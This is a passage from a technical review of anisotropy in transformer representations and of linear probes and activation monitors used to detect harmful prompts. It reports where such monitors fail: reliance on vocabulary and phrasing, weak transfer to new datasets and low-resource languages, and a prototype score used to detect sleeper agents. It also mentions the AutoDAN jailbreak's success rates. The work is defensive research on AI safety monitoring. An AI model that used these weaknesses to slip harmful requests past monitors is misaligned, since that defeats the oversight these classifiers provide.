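The oldest explanation for anisotropy is token frequency. When a model predicts the next token, each training step moves the output vector of every wrong token w by −η·p_w·h, where h is the model's current activation vector, p_w is the probability it gave to w, and η is the step size. A rare token is almost always a wrong answer, so nearly all of its updates push it away from the activations, and rare tokens drift together in one direction. Many models use the same vectors to represent their input, so the drift carries into the layers above. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reviews this account and cites a supporting finding that subtracting the mean vector makes the representations almost perfectly isotropic.

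Godey and colleagues doubt that token frequency alone explains anisotropy. They measured average cosine similarity in models that take characters or bytes as input, which have few or no rare tokens. All of these models were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that also predict characters or bytes seemed more anisotropic. Speech models had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer, and most image transformers had some anisotropic layers.

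Godey and colleagues propose self-attention as a possible cause of anisotropy. They added a common vector to random inputs and fed them into an untrained transformer block. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, whatever the length of the common vector. Lengthening the vector also made the attention weights more unequal. The attention formula helps explain why. If k̄ is the mean key, each score q_i·k_j equals q_i·k̄ + q_i·(k_j − k̄). The first term is the same for every token j, so it cancels when softmax turns the scores into weights. The second grows with the length of q_i. A large component shared by all queries can therefore turn small differences between keys into sharply focused attention. In checkpoints from BERT's training, Godey and colleagues saw the average query and the average key drift in the same or opposite directions while attention sharpened.

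But "inherent" is too strong. The same experiments include two image transformers that use self-attention, MiT and ViT. MiT's average cosine stays close to zero, and ViT's is low in all layers. ResNet-50, an image network without attention, is anisotropic in its early layers. Self-attention may encourage crowding, but it doesn't guarantee it and isn't the only source. It also can't by itself explain a difference between encoders and decoders, since both use self-attention.

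Bernas and colleagues found that the effect of token frequency varies between models. They measured how far each token's input vector strayed from its own average position during the later part of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 decoders, frequent tokens strayed less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log-frequency. In EuroBERT, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller version and 0.1 for the larger. They suggest that EuroBERT differs because its training hides half of the tokens and because its data weights languages more equally than ordinary web text does. The language weighting is unrelated to EuroBERT being an encoder.

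Another test by Bernas and colleagues supports that reading. They measured how strongly training gradients act along the main directions of a layer's early activations, relative to the same number of other directions. A high ratio means training keeps strengthening directions that already dominate. Late in training, the ratio at the middle layer was 2.3 in the larger EuroBERT encoder, 22 in the decoder OLMo-1B and 337 in ModernCamemBERT, a French encoder. One encoder's ratio was therefore far below the decoder's and the other's was far above it, although Bernas and colleagues describe the effect as weaker in encoders.

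### The first token and the middle-layer peak

In many decoders the vector for the first token becomes enormous in the middle layers, often a thousand times as long as the others. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that this alone forces high anisotropy within a prompt. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The square of the largest singular value is at least as large as the sum of squared projections onto any one direction. Along the first token's own direction, that sum is M + αR, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens line up with it. The total is M + R, so the uncentred share is at least

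(M + αR) / (M + R)

If the first token has length 1,000 and the 99 other tokens have length 1, the share is at least 99.99% even if α is 0. If the first token has length 10 instead, the guaranteed minimum drops to 50%.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward part adds to the first token. The token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the crowding didn't appear. The entropy of the singular values, a measure of spread, stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to its usual 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the large vector in more than one stage, so the crowding disappears only if all the stages are removed.

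*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the jump in Qwen3-4B to its seventh layer, where the normalisation and feed-forward weights together amplify the first token's vector. From that layer on, the vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the input text.

This may also account for much of the middle-layer peak that Razzhigaev and colleagues found, even though they centre their data. Suppose a batch of 4,096 token vectors comes from eight passages, and the first token of each has length 1,000 while the rest have length 1. If the eight long vectors point the same way, the mean vector has a length of at most 3, so subtracting it barely changes them, and their shared direction holds over 99.9% of the variance. The other 4,088 vectors could still be spread quite evenly. The first token's vector is dominant in the middle layers and loses its lead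 in the last ones, which matches where the peak occurs. Repeating the measurement without first tokens would show how much of the peak they cause. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied only decoders, so their work doesn't establish whether encoders lack the effect.

A safety classifier that reads only a decoder's last token doesn't read the first token's giant vector, but one that uses mean pooling includes it in the average. By the earlier count, "How can I kill a Python process?" has eight tokens and "How can I kill a person?" has seven. If the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the rest have length 1, the first token contributes 125 to the first prompt's average and 143 to the second's, while all the other tokens together contribute at most about 1. The difference between the pooled vectors would mostly reflect prompt length, and very little of it would reflect harm. Leaving out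 the first token, or rescaling every token's vector before averaging, avoids the problem.

### Whether crowding harms a classifier

A common offset does no harm to a linear classifier that has a bias term. Return to the 100 orthogonal texts and suppose that a classifier with weights w and bias b separates the harmful from the harmless ones. After we add c to every text, the same w with a bias of b − w·c gives

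w·(x + c) + (b − w·c) = w·x + b

The scores and ‖w‖ are unchanged, so every text stays the same distance from the boundary even though the average cosine has risen from 0 to 0.99.

A dominant direction of variance remains after centring, but it need not affect the classifier, which can give it zero weight if it is at right angles to the direction that separates harmful from harmless text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that linear classifiers on frozen decoders did best at middle depths, where crowding is strongest.

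Good separation also produces some anisotropy. Suppose two equally common classes in 100 dimensions have the same standard deviation in every direction, and their centroids are four standard deviations apart (D = 4). The line between the centroids then holds about 5% of the total variance, compared with 1% if the classes coincided. A backbone with a perfectly even space could not contain a large harm concept, and Bernas and colleagues cite earlier findings of a conflict between evenness and clustering.

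Anisotropy does degrade other operations, cosine scoring most of all. In the example with c, two identical texts still have a cosine of 1, but two unrelated texts now have a cosine of 0.99. The range from unrelated to identical is now a hundredth of its former width, so a rule that accepts any text with a cosine above 0.8 accepts every text.

An L2 penalty adds a multiple of ‖w‖² to the training loss to keep the weights small. If the penalty doesn't apply to the bias, the offset c still has no effect. But many pipelines first rescale every vector to length 1. With the offset, this divides every vector by √101, so two texts that were 1.41 apart are now 0.14 apart. To keep the same scores, w must be about ten times as long, which makes the penalty 101 times as large. The same penalty setting therefore restrains a classifier much more on an anisotropic backbone. Subtracting the mean before rescaling,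 or tuning the penalty for each backbone, corrects this.

Low-precision arithmetic can lose information when one coordinate is much larger than the others. In the last layer of XLNet, a model that learns to predict tokens in shuffled order, Timkey and van Schijndel found one coordinate with an average value of 180. The others average about −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose we store such a vector in 8 bits, with 127 equal steps on each side of zero and a single scale for all coordinates. Each step is then 1.42 wide, and every value between −0.71 and 0.71 becomes 0. If the smaller coordinates are roughly bell-shaped in distribution, about 64% of them become 0. Better schemes use several scales, and Shi and colleagues list attempts to suppress the outlying coordinates.

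### Similarity to safe text: a worked failure

Developers often have many safe replies and few unsafe ones, so one shortcut is to score a new reply by its cosine with the average vector of the safe replies, called the safe prototype. Zanbaghi and colleagues (2025) used such a score to detect sleeper agents, which are models that behave badly when they encounter a hidden trigger. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) explains why this method can fail and tests it on encoders and decoders.

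Let all vectors have length 1, and let μ_s and μ_u be the means of the safe and unsafe replies. The prototype score of a reply z is z·e, where e = μ_s/‖μ_s‖ is the direction of the safe mean. On average, safe replies outscore unsafe ones by

‖μ_s‖ − μ_u·e

This is the length of the safe mean minus the distance that the unsafe mean reaches in the same direction. It can be negative, and a developer can't determine its sign from safe examples alone, however many there are. Suppose the safe mean has length 0.6. If 70% of unsafe replies lie at e and 30% at −e, their mean reaches 0.4 and the difference is 0.2. If the split is 90 to 10 and the safe data are the same, the unsafe mean reaches 0.8 and the difference is −0.2.

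Anisotropy can easily cause the bad case. When a large common vector dominates both means, e points mostly along that vector, and the score measures how typical a reply is of text in general. Scoring with z·(μ_s − μ_u) fixes this. The average score of safe replies then exceeds that of unsafe replies by ‖μ_s − μ_u‖², which can't be negative. The subtraction also cancels whatever the two classes have in common.

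Kadadekar tested both scores on four frozen models. Two are sentence encoders, MiniLM and mpnet, which specialise in comparing sentence meanings. The other two are instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 decoders with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, for which Kadadekar averaged the final-layer vectors of all tokens. Of the three datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF have human labels. Kadadekar kept only the prompts in these two that had both a safe and an unsafe reply, so that the prompt's topic could not reveal the label. Aegis 2.0 was labelled by a jury of language models and was not matched in this way. All replies to a prompt stayed in the same split, and the models received only the reply.

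The table gives the AUC of each score and the cosine between the safe and unsafe means. The last column shows the result of a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on the same vectors.

| Dataset | Backbone | Cosine between class means | Safe prototype | Safe minus unsafe | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | MiniLM | 0.947 | 0.533 | 0.588 | 0.632 |
| BeaverTails | mpnet | 0.951 | 0.509 | 0.590 | 0.639 |
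| BeaverTails | Qwen 0.5B | 0.999 | 0.545 | 0.617 | 0.690 |
| BeaverTails | Qwen 3B | 0.999 | 0.529 | 0.622 | 0.695 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | MiniLM | 0.967 | 0.491 | 0.668 | 0.733 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | mpnet | 0.964 | 0.457 | 0.690 | 0.775 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen 0.5B | 0.998 | 0.501 | 0.716 | 0.819 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen 3B | 0.999 | 0.481 | 0.738 | 0.843 |
| Aegis | MiniLM | 0.837 | 0.358 | 0.772 | 0.818 |
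| Aegis | mpnet | 0.825 | 0.389 | 0.793 | 0.856 |
| Aegis | Qwen 0.5B | 0.997 | 0.381 | 0.754 | 0.843 |
| Aegis | Qwen 3B | 0.998 | 0.405 | 0.761 | 0.857 |

On the human-labelled data, the prototype score, which measures similarity to safe examples, is close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.457 to 0.545. The safe-minus-unsafe direction reaches 0.588 to 0.738, so the vectors contain information about harm that the prototype does not capture. On Aegis, the prototype ranks unsafe replies above safe ones more often than not. A logistic regression on twelve style features, such as length, punctuation and refusal phrases, beats the prototype in all twelve rows.

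Even the better score rejects too many safe replies to work as a filter. Kadadekar set each threshold so that about 5% of unsafe replies would pass. With MiniLM, the safe-minus-unsafe direction then accepted 17.0% of safe replies on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the prototype accepted 6.1%. The direction and the prototype accepted 24.5% and 1.9% on Aegis, and 8.4% and 8.2% on BeaverTails.

A developer without unsafe labels could subtract the mean of unlabelled replies, μ_m, from the mean of safe replies, μ_s. If a fraction π of the unlabelled replies is unsafe and they otherwise resemble the labelled data, then μ_s − μ_m = π(μ_s − μ_u), where μ_u is the mean of unsafe replies. This difference has the right direction but shrinks as π falls. With the unaltered validation data, of which 29 to 57% was unsafe, this method recovered part or most of the improvement. At 5% unsafe, the AUC fell back to between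 0.460 and 0.563 because differences between the safe replies in the two samples outweighed the weakened signal. Those differences arose partly by chance and partly because the samples had different compositions. Using 80 to 634 labelled unsafe replies worked much better, with an AUC of 0.571 to 0.791.

In the table, the Qwen decoders have almost parallel class means, with cosines of at least 0.997, while the sentence encoders' means are further apart in angle. Yet logistic regression on each Qwen model beats logistic regression on mpnet by 0.044 to 0.068 AUC on both human-labelled datasets, which suggests that crowding does not harm linear classification. The decoders do better even though Kadadekar rescaled all vectors to length 1 and used the same penalty throughout, which would restrain the more crowded decoders more. Crowding alone does not explain the prototype's failures either, since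 its worst result (0.358) comes from MiniLM on Aegis, where the cosine between the class means is among the lowest.

These comparisons don't isolate architecture. The decoders are several times larger than the encoders, have wider vectors and were instruction-tuned. They also read up to 512 tokens, against 256 for MiniLM and 384 for mpnet. The encoders were trained for sentence comparison, which teaches them to give unrelated sentences dissimilar vectors. That training could explain their lower cosines even if their attention pattern had no effect.

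The decoders' lead also depends on the data. Kadadekar fitted the safe-minus-unsafe direction on BeaverTails and tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen models reached AUCs of 0.690 and 0.698, and the encoders 0.648 and 0.657. On Aegis, the encoders did better, with 0.628 and 0.682 against 0.577 and 0.559 for Qwen. Part of any score on Aegis may come from the topic of the conversation, because the prompts alone give an AUC of 0.621 to 0.649.

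## What linear probes show about harm in model activations

The logistic regressions that Kadadekar fitted to frozen encoders and decoders are linear probes. Researchers use probes to look for harm concepts because the backbone stays fixed, so a probe can only find what the activations already contain. A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on which harmless texts the researcher chose for comparison.

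### Training and interpreting a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs n labelled texts through the backbone and saves one vector x_i for each, often the last token's vector at some layer. An optimiser then finds the w and b that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·x_i + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where y_i is +1 for a harmful text and −1 for a harmless one. The first term shrinks as texts move further onto the correct side of the boundary. The second is an L2 penalty of strength λ. The researcher repeats this at every layer, picks a layer using texts held back for that purpose, and reports accuracy on texts that played no part in either step. Some studies use a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with wide margins, or simply take the difference between the class means as w.

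A linear probe's high accuracy on unseen texts means that a weighted sum of the activations can predict the labels. The backbone may never use that sum, and testing whether it does requires changing the activations and checking the effect on the output. The sum may also measure something other than harm, such as the presence of words like "kill".

Probe accuracy also depends on the backbone's training data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares versions of the decoder Olmo-1B pretrained with and without added toxic text, using a separate toxicity probe for each attention head. Average probe accuracy was higher with the toxic text (p = 0.0002). Since the architecture was the same, a difference in probe accuracy between two backbones may come from their training data rather than their architecture.

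### One harm direction or many

If harm were a single concept, probes for weapons, employment scams and racial hate should all find roughly the same direction. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes, one per category of harm, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated most of the work on Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. Each probe used ten harmful prompts from its category and ten ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and it classified every token's vector rather than one vector per prompt. On Llama, mean test accuracy was about 0.90 and mean AUC about 0.97. These figures are rough because each probe was tested on a tenth of its data, or about two prompts' worth of tokens.

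Shah and colleagues counted the dimensions that the 55 directions span by stacking the weight vectors in a matrix and computing its singular values. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular directions that hold 95% of the total squared length. In Llama, it was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last. If the vectors had equal lengths and equal angles between them, an effective rank of 1 would require a cosine of at least about 0.95 between any two.

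However, every probe used the same ten Alpaca prompts as its harmless class. We can write each weight vector as m + d_k, where m is common to all probes and d_k is specific to category k. If m has length 5 and the d_k have length 1 and are perpendicular to m and to each other, the first singular direction accounts for about 96% of the total squared singular values. The effective rank is then 1, even though the d_k point in 55 different directions. The shared part m could reflect harm, but it could also reflect anything else that distinguishes all 55 sets of prompts from the ten Alpaca prompts, including their phrasing.

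The highest-scoring words support this suspicion. "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the" are among the top ten for both the weapons and data-theft probes. When Shah and colleagues clustered the weight vectors, the clusters matched the dataset's broader harm categories no better than chance.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used different negatives and found several directions. It trained probes for six moral themes, such as care versus harm and loyalty versus betrayal, on OLMo base models, pairing each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, syntax and topic. The mean cosine between the six directions was 0.26, against 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. Six unit vectors with cosines of 0.26 have only 38% of their squared length in the first singular direction, and reaching 95% takes all six. The themes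 therefore share a component but are largely distinct. The matched negatives probably explain much of the difference between the studies, although this one also tested moral themes rather than harm categories, and base models rather than chat models.

Even for one category, information about harm is spread across more than one direction. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a second probe on what was left. Mean accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. This can happen because a probe gives more weight to directions with little noise, so its direction differs from the line between the class means. Suppose the means differ by 1 along each of two axes, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The best direction is (1, 4), which gives an error of 13%. After it is removed, the classes still differ along (4, −1), which gives an error of 36%. With thousands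 of dimensions, much more information can remain.

Shah and colleagues also tested whether Llama relies on these directions. They removed all 55 while the model answered 100 harmful requests, and the share of safe replies went from 89% to 91%. If the model needed the directions to recognise requests it should refuse, the share should have dropped. Pushing the activations away from the dominant harm direction had a much larger effect, and at the best setting every reply was safe. The push also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack, from 94% to 50% on Llama, but on Qwen AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without it. A strong push along a direction can change a model's output even if the model normally makes little use of that direction, so the removal test is better evidence of whether Llama relies on these directions.

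### Accuracy and ranking on new data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, are the best-known critics of harm probes. They trained support vector machines on the last token's final-layer vector in seven instruction-tuned decoders with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes learned to separate harmless Alpaca prompts from harmful prompts in either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and their accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets exceeded 98%. They were then tested on three new datasets, Dolly (ordinary instructions), HarmBench and AdvBench (both harmful instructions). Wang, Wei and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, though some falls on Dolly were as small as 4.

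Each new dataset contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so accuracy is the share of prompts on the correct side of the probe's threshold. On Dolly, the probes correctly classified 79 to 95% of prompts as harmless. On HarmBench, probes trained with harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval detected 10.5 to 30.5% of prompts, and those trained with harmful prompts from ForbiddenQuestions detected 0 to 7.5%. A threshold that is too high for the new prompts would produce this pattern even if the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones.

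Wang and colleagues report no AUC, and their accuracies are consistent with a wide range of values. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the ForbiddenQuestions probe scored 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts and 0.5% of the harmful HarmBench prompts above the threshold. The AUC would be about 0.95 if the other HarmBench prompts all scored just below the threshold but above the remaining Dolly prompts, and close to 0 if they all scored below every Dolly prompt. A badly placed threshold can't be the whole problem, though, because in six of the seven decoders this probe flagged a larger share of Dolly prompts than of HarmBench prompts.

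Probes rank unfamiliar data more reliably when their training data is more varied. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trains probes on 28 datasets of harmless and malicious inputs and tests them on a 29th, holding out each dataset in turn. The best design, which weights tokens by attention, had a mean AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) runs a similar test with 13 datasets on three decoders, ranking the malicious prompts from each held-out dataset against one shared pool of harmless prompts. Plain probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.81 on HarmBench, and those on Qwen3.5-9B averaged around 0.95.

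Results are worse with fixed thresholds. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) also holds out one dataset at a time. Its Llama-3.1-8B probe correctly classified 94% of harmless prompts but only 71% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. Accuracy on these two datasets fell to 45% when both were held out together, because they are similar and the probe could no longer train on one when tested on the other. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), thresholds that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

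### Words, phrasing and meaning

To find out what their probes had learned, Wang and colleagues also trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short phrases, on the same datasets. These classifiers were 84 to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. Probes on the decoders' first layer, where little processing has taken place, reached 94 to 98%. High accuracy on the familiar test sets therefore doesn't show that a probe has learned anything deeper than vocabulary. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly traces most of a toxicity probe's confidence to a small set of word-related features in early layers.

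In another experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of prompts with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original datasets wrongly flagged 63 to 92% of these prompts. On AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes correctly passed 21 to 37% of them, and 83 to 100% after GPT-4o rephrased them without changing the meaning. The probes had evidently learned how harmful prompts are phrased. They had also learned vocabulary, since they flagged 40 to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which include the Python question.

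The choice between base and instruction-tuned decoders made little difference. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval and tested on AdvBench caught 33.1% with the base version of Gemma-3-4B and 34.2% with the instruction-tuned version. The figures were 46.7% and 41.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 45.7% and 43.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. Wang and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as marginally better, but only Gemma's was.

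The decoders themselves could identify harmful prompts. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them to classify prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy was 96.5 to 100%. Those prompts are mostly obvious cases, so the result doesn't show that the decoders would pass the bomb-and-bread test. But on five more varied datasets, Yang and colleagues also found that asking eight decoders for a verdict gave higher F1 scores (83 to 87) than HSF, a classifier that uses their hidden states (73 to 76). *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares activation monitors with a model's own refusals at equal false-alarm rates and finds no advantage for the monitors.

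### Matched pairs

Testing the argument about vocabulary requires pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share a topic and similar phrasing. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built 450 such pairs. In one, the harmful prompt asks to deploy malware and the harmless prompt asks to analyse it during an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the candidates and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. The main set, Twin-70, has 70 pairs. The backbones were five instruction-tuned decoders of 7 to 32 billion parameters, two of them modified to weaken refusal.

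Schwarz first trained probes on 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca instructions, using the difference between class means. The probes separated other AdvBench prompts from XSTest's safe prompts with an AUC of 0.996 to 0.999, but their AUC on Twin-70 was only 0.701 to 0.860. With thresholds set on AdvBench, they caught 94 to 100% of Twin-70's harmful requests but also flagged 69 to 99% of the harmless twins. The Llama probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless twins.

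That probe flagged none of the 250 safe XSTest prompts, although Wang and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 40 to 80% on the same prompts. The probes differ in layer, token pooling, fitting method and threshold. A safe prompt that is hard for one probe to classify can be easy for another, and a low false-alarm rate on XSTest doesn't guarantee a low rate on other harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

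The probes did better at ranking requests within pairs, scoring the harmful request above its harmless counterpart in 83 to 93% of cases. But a single threshold can still fail to separate harmful from harmless requests when topic shifts both scores in a pair. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 9 and 8, and those about fraud score 6 and 5. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold that catches both harmful requests also flags the harmless malware request.

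The table gives the AUC on Twin-70 for different inputs to the classifier. The inputs in the two lexical rows are words or short character sequences, weighted by how distinctive they are, without any language model. MiniLM is the small sentence encoder from Kadadekar's comparison.

| Input to the classifier | Trained on AdvBench and Alpaca | Trained on other matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder activations | 0.799–0.893 | 0.980–0.995 |
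| Words | 0.535 | 0.955 |
| Character sequences | 0.567 | 0.954 |
| MiniLM vectors | – | 0.908 |

In the decoder row, the first column covers five models with logistic regression, and the second covers three models with linear and nonlinear classifiers. The first column is good evidence that activations carry more information than vocabulary alone. Word-based classifiers matched the probes on the familiar data but were close to guessing on the pairs, while the probes kept much of their ranking ability. The second column shows that the decoders contained the distinction, which classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had largely missed. Word-based classifiers also did well after training on pairs, so the pairs contain clues in their wording, perhaps because verbs like "deploy" and "analyse" recur.

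More careful training helped even without matched pairs. Schwarz fitted a mean-difference probe on 3,008 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories, and adjusted it for how much the activations vary in each direction, as the Mahalanobis distance does. On three decoders, its AUC on Twin-70 was 0.945 to 0.974. With a threshold set on the same collection, it caught 87 to 97% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 13 to 26% of harmless ones. Matched examples also help against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), adding clean copies of attacked conversations to the training data cut false alarms on such copies from 59% to 17%.

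### Hard negatives across languages

Safety training uses mostly English, so researchers have asked whether English harm probes work in other languages. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained two sets of English probes on two instruction-tuned decoders, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. One set learned to separate AdvBench from Alpaca, which they call easy negatives. The other learned to separate XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts from its 250 safe ones, the hard negatives. (Their paper describes the 200 as safe, apparently by mistake.) They then machine-translated the prompts into nine languages and computed the AUC of the English probes on each. These are some of the results:

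| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The probes seem to work in almost every language when the negatives are easy, but with hard negatives they lose much of their accuracy in Telugu and Swahili and perform close to chance in Amharic. The English scores stay near 1 because the probe trained on other XSTest prompts and could learn what distinguishes the safe prompts from the unsafe ones.

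Easy negatives were also easiest to separate at layer 13 in Qwen and layer 3 in Aya, while hard negatives were easiest to separate at layer 23 in Qwen and layer 20 in Aya. This fits the idea that early layers are enough to pick up vocabulary and phrasing, but telling "kill a person" from "kill a Python process" takes more processing. The two conditions differ in training data and layer as well as in the negatives.

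To test whether bad translation could explain the losses, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured the overlap with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese had almost the same overlap (68.6 and 67.6), but Qwen's AUC fell by 0.208 from easy to hard negatives in Telugu and by only 0.019 in Vietnamese. However, back-translation can miss the error that matters most for XSTest. If a system translates the "kill" in the Python question with a word that means only "murder", it may well translate that word back as "kill". The overlap would then look perfect even though the Telugu prompt was nonsensical or even harmful. Native speakers would have to check the translations to settle this.

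The number of tokens per word may also explain the losses. Qwen's tokenizer uses about 8 tokens in Telugu for each English word and about 1 in Mandarin. When Balani and Panda controlled for both this and translation overlap, the losses no longer had a statistically significant link to how well resourced a language is. Hindi is an exception, with about as many tokens per word as Amharic on Qwen but a loss of only 0.069. Nine languages are too few to separate these possible causes, and the two backbones tested are both decoders.

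### Combining layers and adding a prompt

If different layers contain different clues about harm, a classifier that uses all of them should do better than one that uses only the last. Jiao and colleagues tested this with SIREN, the classifier described earlier that feeds selected activations to a small neural network. The probe at each layer has a penalty on the sum of its absolute weights, which drives most of them towards zero. SIREN ranks the activations by weight and keeps the smallest set whose weights add up to a chosen share of the total. It then multiplies each layer's selected activations by

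α_l = (f_l − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

where f_l is the F1 of that layer's probe on validation data. Three layers with F1 of 70, 80 and 85 get weights of 0, 0.67 and 1, so the worst layer always drops out.

Jiao and colleagues used the decoders that Meta and the Qwen Team had built guard models on. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts.

| Backbone | SIREN, mean of seven benchmarks | Guard model, mean of seven | SIREN, WildGuard | Guard model, WildGuard |
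|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 | 86.5 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 | 86.7 | 81.3 |

SIREN's averages differ by only 1.1 points across two model families and a thirteenfold range of sizes, while the guard models' averages differ by 12.7 points. With the same training data and read-out, the choice among these decoders had little effect on SIREN's average. SIREN's lead over the guard models is harder to interpret because SIREN was trained on the benchmarks' own training splits. In the 8-billion-parameter class, it also outperformed them by an average of 11.2% in F1 on Think, a set of reasoning traces it was not trained on. That is better evidence of a real advantage, but it doesn't show how much comes from using many layers and how much from SIREN's training data.

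A short prompt can also make harm easier to detect in a frozen decoder's activations. David and Fomin appended an instruction to label the input "malicious" or "benign" and took the probe's input vector from the end of that instruction. Average AUC on held-out datasets rose over no added text by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen, which had little room to improve. Asking for the labels "A" or "B", without saying what they meant, worked about as well (3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points). On Llama, irrelevant text had almost no effect. On Gemma, prompting made harm directions from different datasets more alike and raised a probe's AUC from 0.74 to 0.93 on a source it had not trained on. A weak probe result may therefore mean that the researcher probed an uninformative position, not that the backbone lacks a harm concept.

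### Probes on encoders

The studies of harm categories, new data, languages and combined layers all used only decoders. The closest encoder study, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021), is older and concerns morality rather than harmful requests. The researchers looked for a "moral direction" in a version of BERT-large that had been further trained to compare sentence meanings. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and computed the principal components of the resulting vectors. They took the first component, which explained 25.64% of the variance, as the moral direction and scored each phrase by its position along it.

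The scores correlated with people's answers to the same questions, at 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 online participants. "Killing time" scored 0.4 and "killing people" −1.0, the bottom of the scale, so the direction doesn't simply track the word "kill". It also identified the more acceptable of two similar statements in 84% of 966 pairs, such as shooting at a paper target versus shooting at a person, without any training on them. Other scores were far from people's answers. "Eating meat", for example, scored −0.6, while the students' average was 0.0 and the online participants' was 0.8.

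The direction also depended on the choice of verbs. With random sets of verbs, the first component explained only about 15% of the variance and correlated moderately or not at all with people's answers. Schramowski and colleagues found no single clear moral direction in the Universal Sentence Encoder, where the first two components explained 12% and 8% of the variance. BERT's result shows that an encoder can distinguish senses of "kill" along one direction, but it doesn't show how wide the margin would be for requests to a chatbot.

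Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, fitted linear classifiers to each layer of both kinds of backbone, but on different tasks, with only decoders used for content safety. Classifiers on the best layers of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct reached an F1 of 0.95, and those on the best layers of Llama Guard 3, at 1 and 8 billion parameters, reached 0.96. All the harmful texts came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, so the classifiers may have separated them by vocabulary and style alone.

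Sawtell and colleagues tested only one encoder, a DeBERTa-v3 model, and only on prompt injection. It scored 0.98, the same as the small Qwen, with fewer than half as many parameters. But its developer had already fine-tuned it to detect prompt injection, while Qwen was a general chat model. In both models, a middle or late-middle layer scored higher than the last layer, by 0.04 in DeBERTa and 0.01 in Qwen. Sawtell and colleagues infer that nearly all transformer language models provide good features for such classifiers, but they didn't test any encoder on harmful content.

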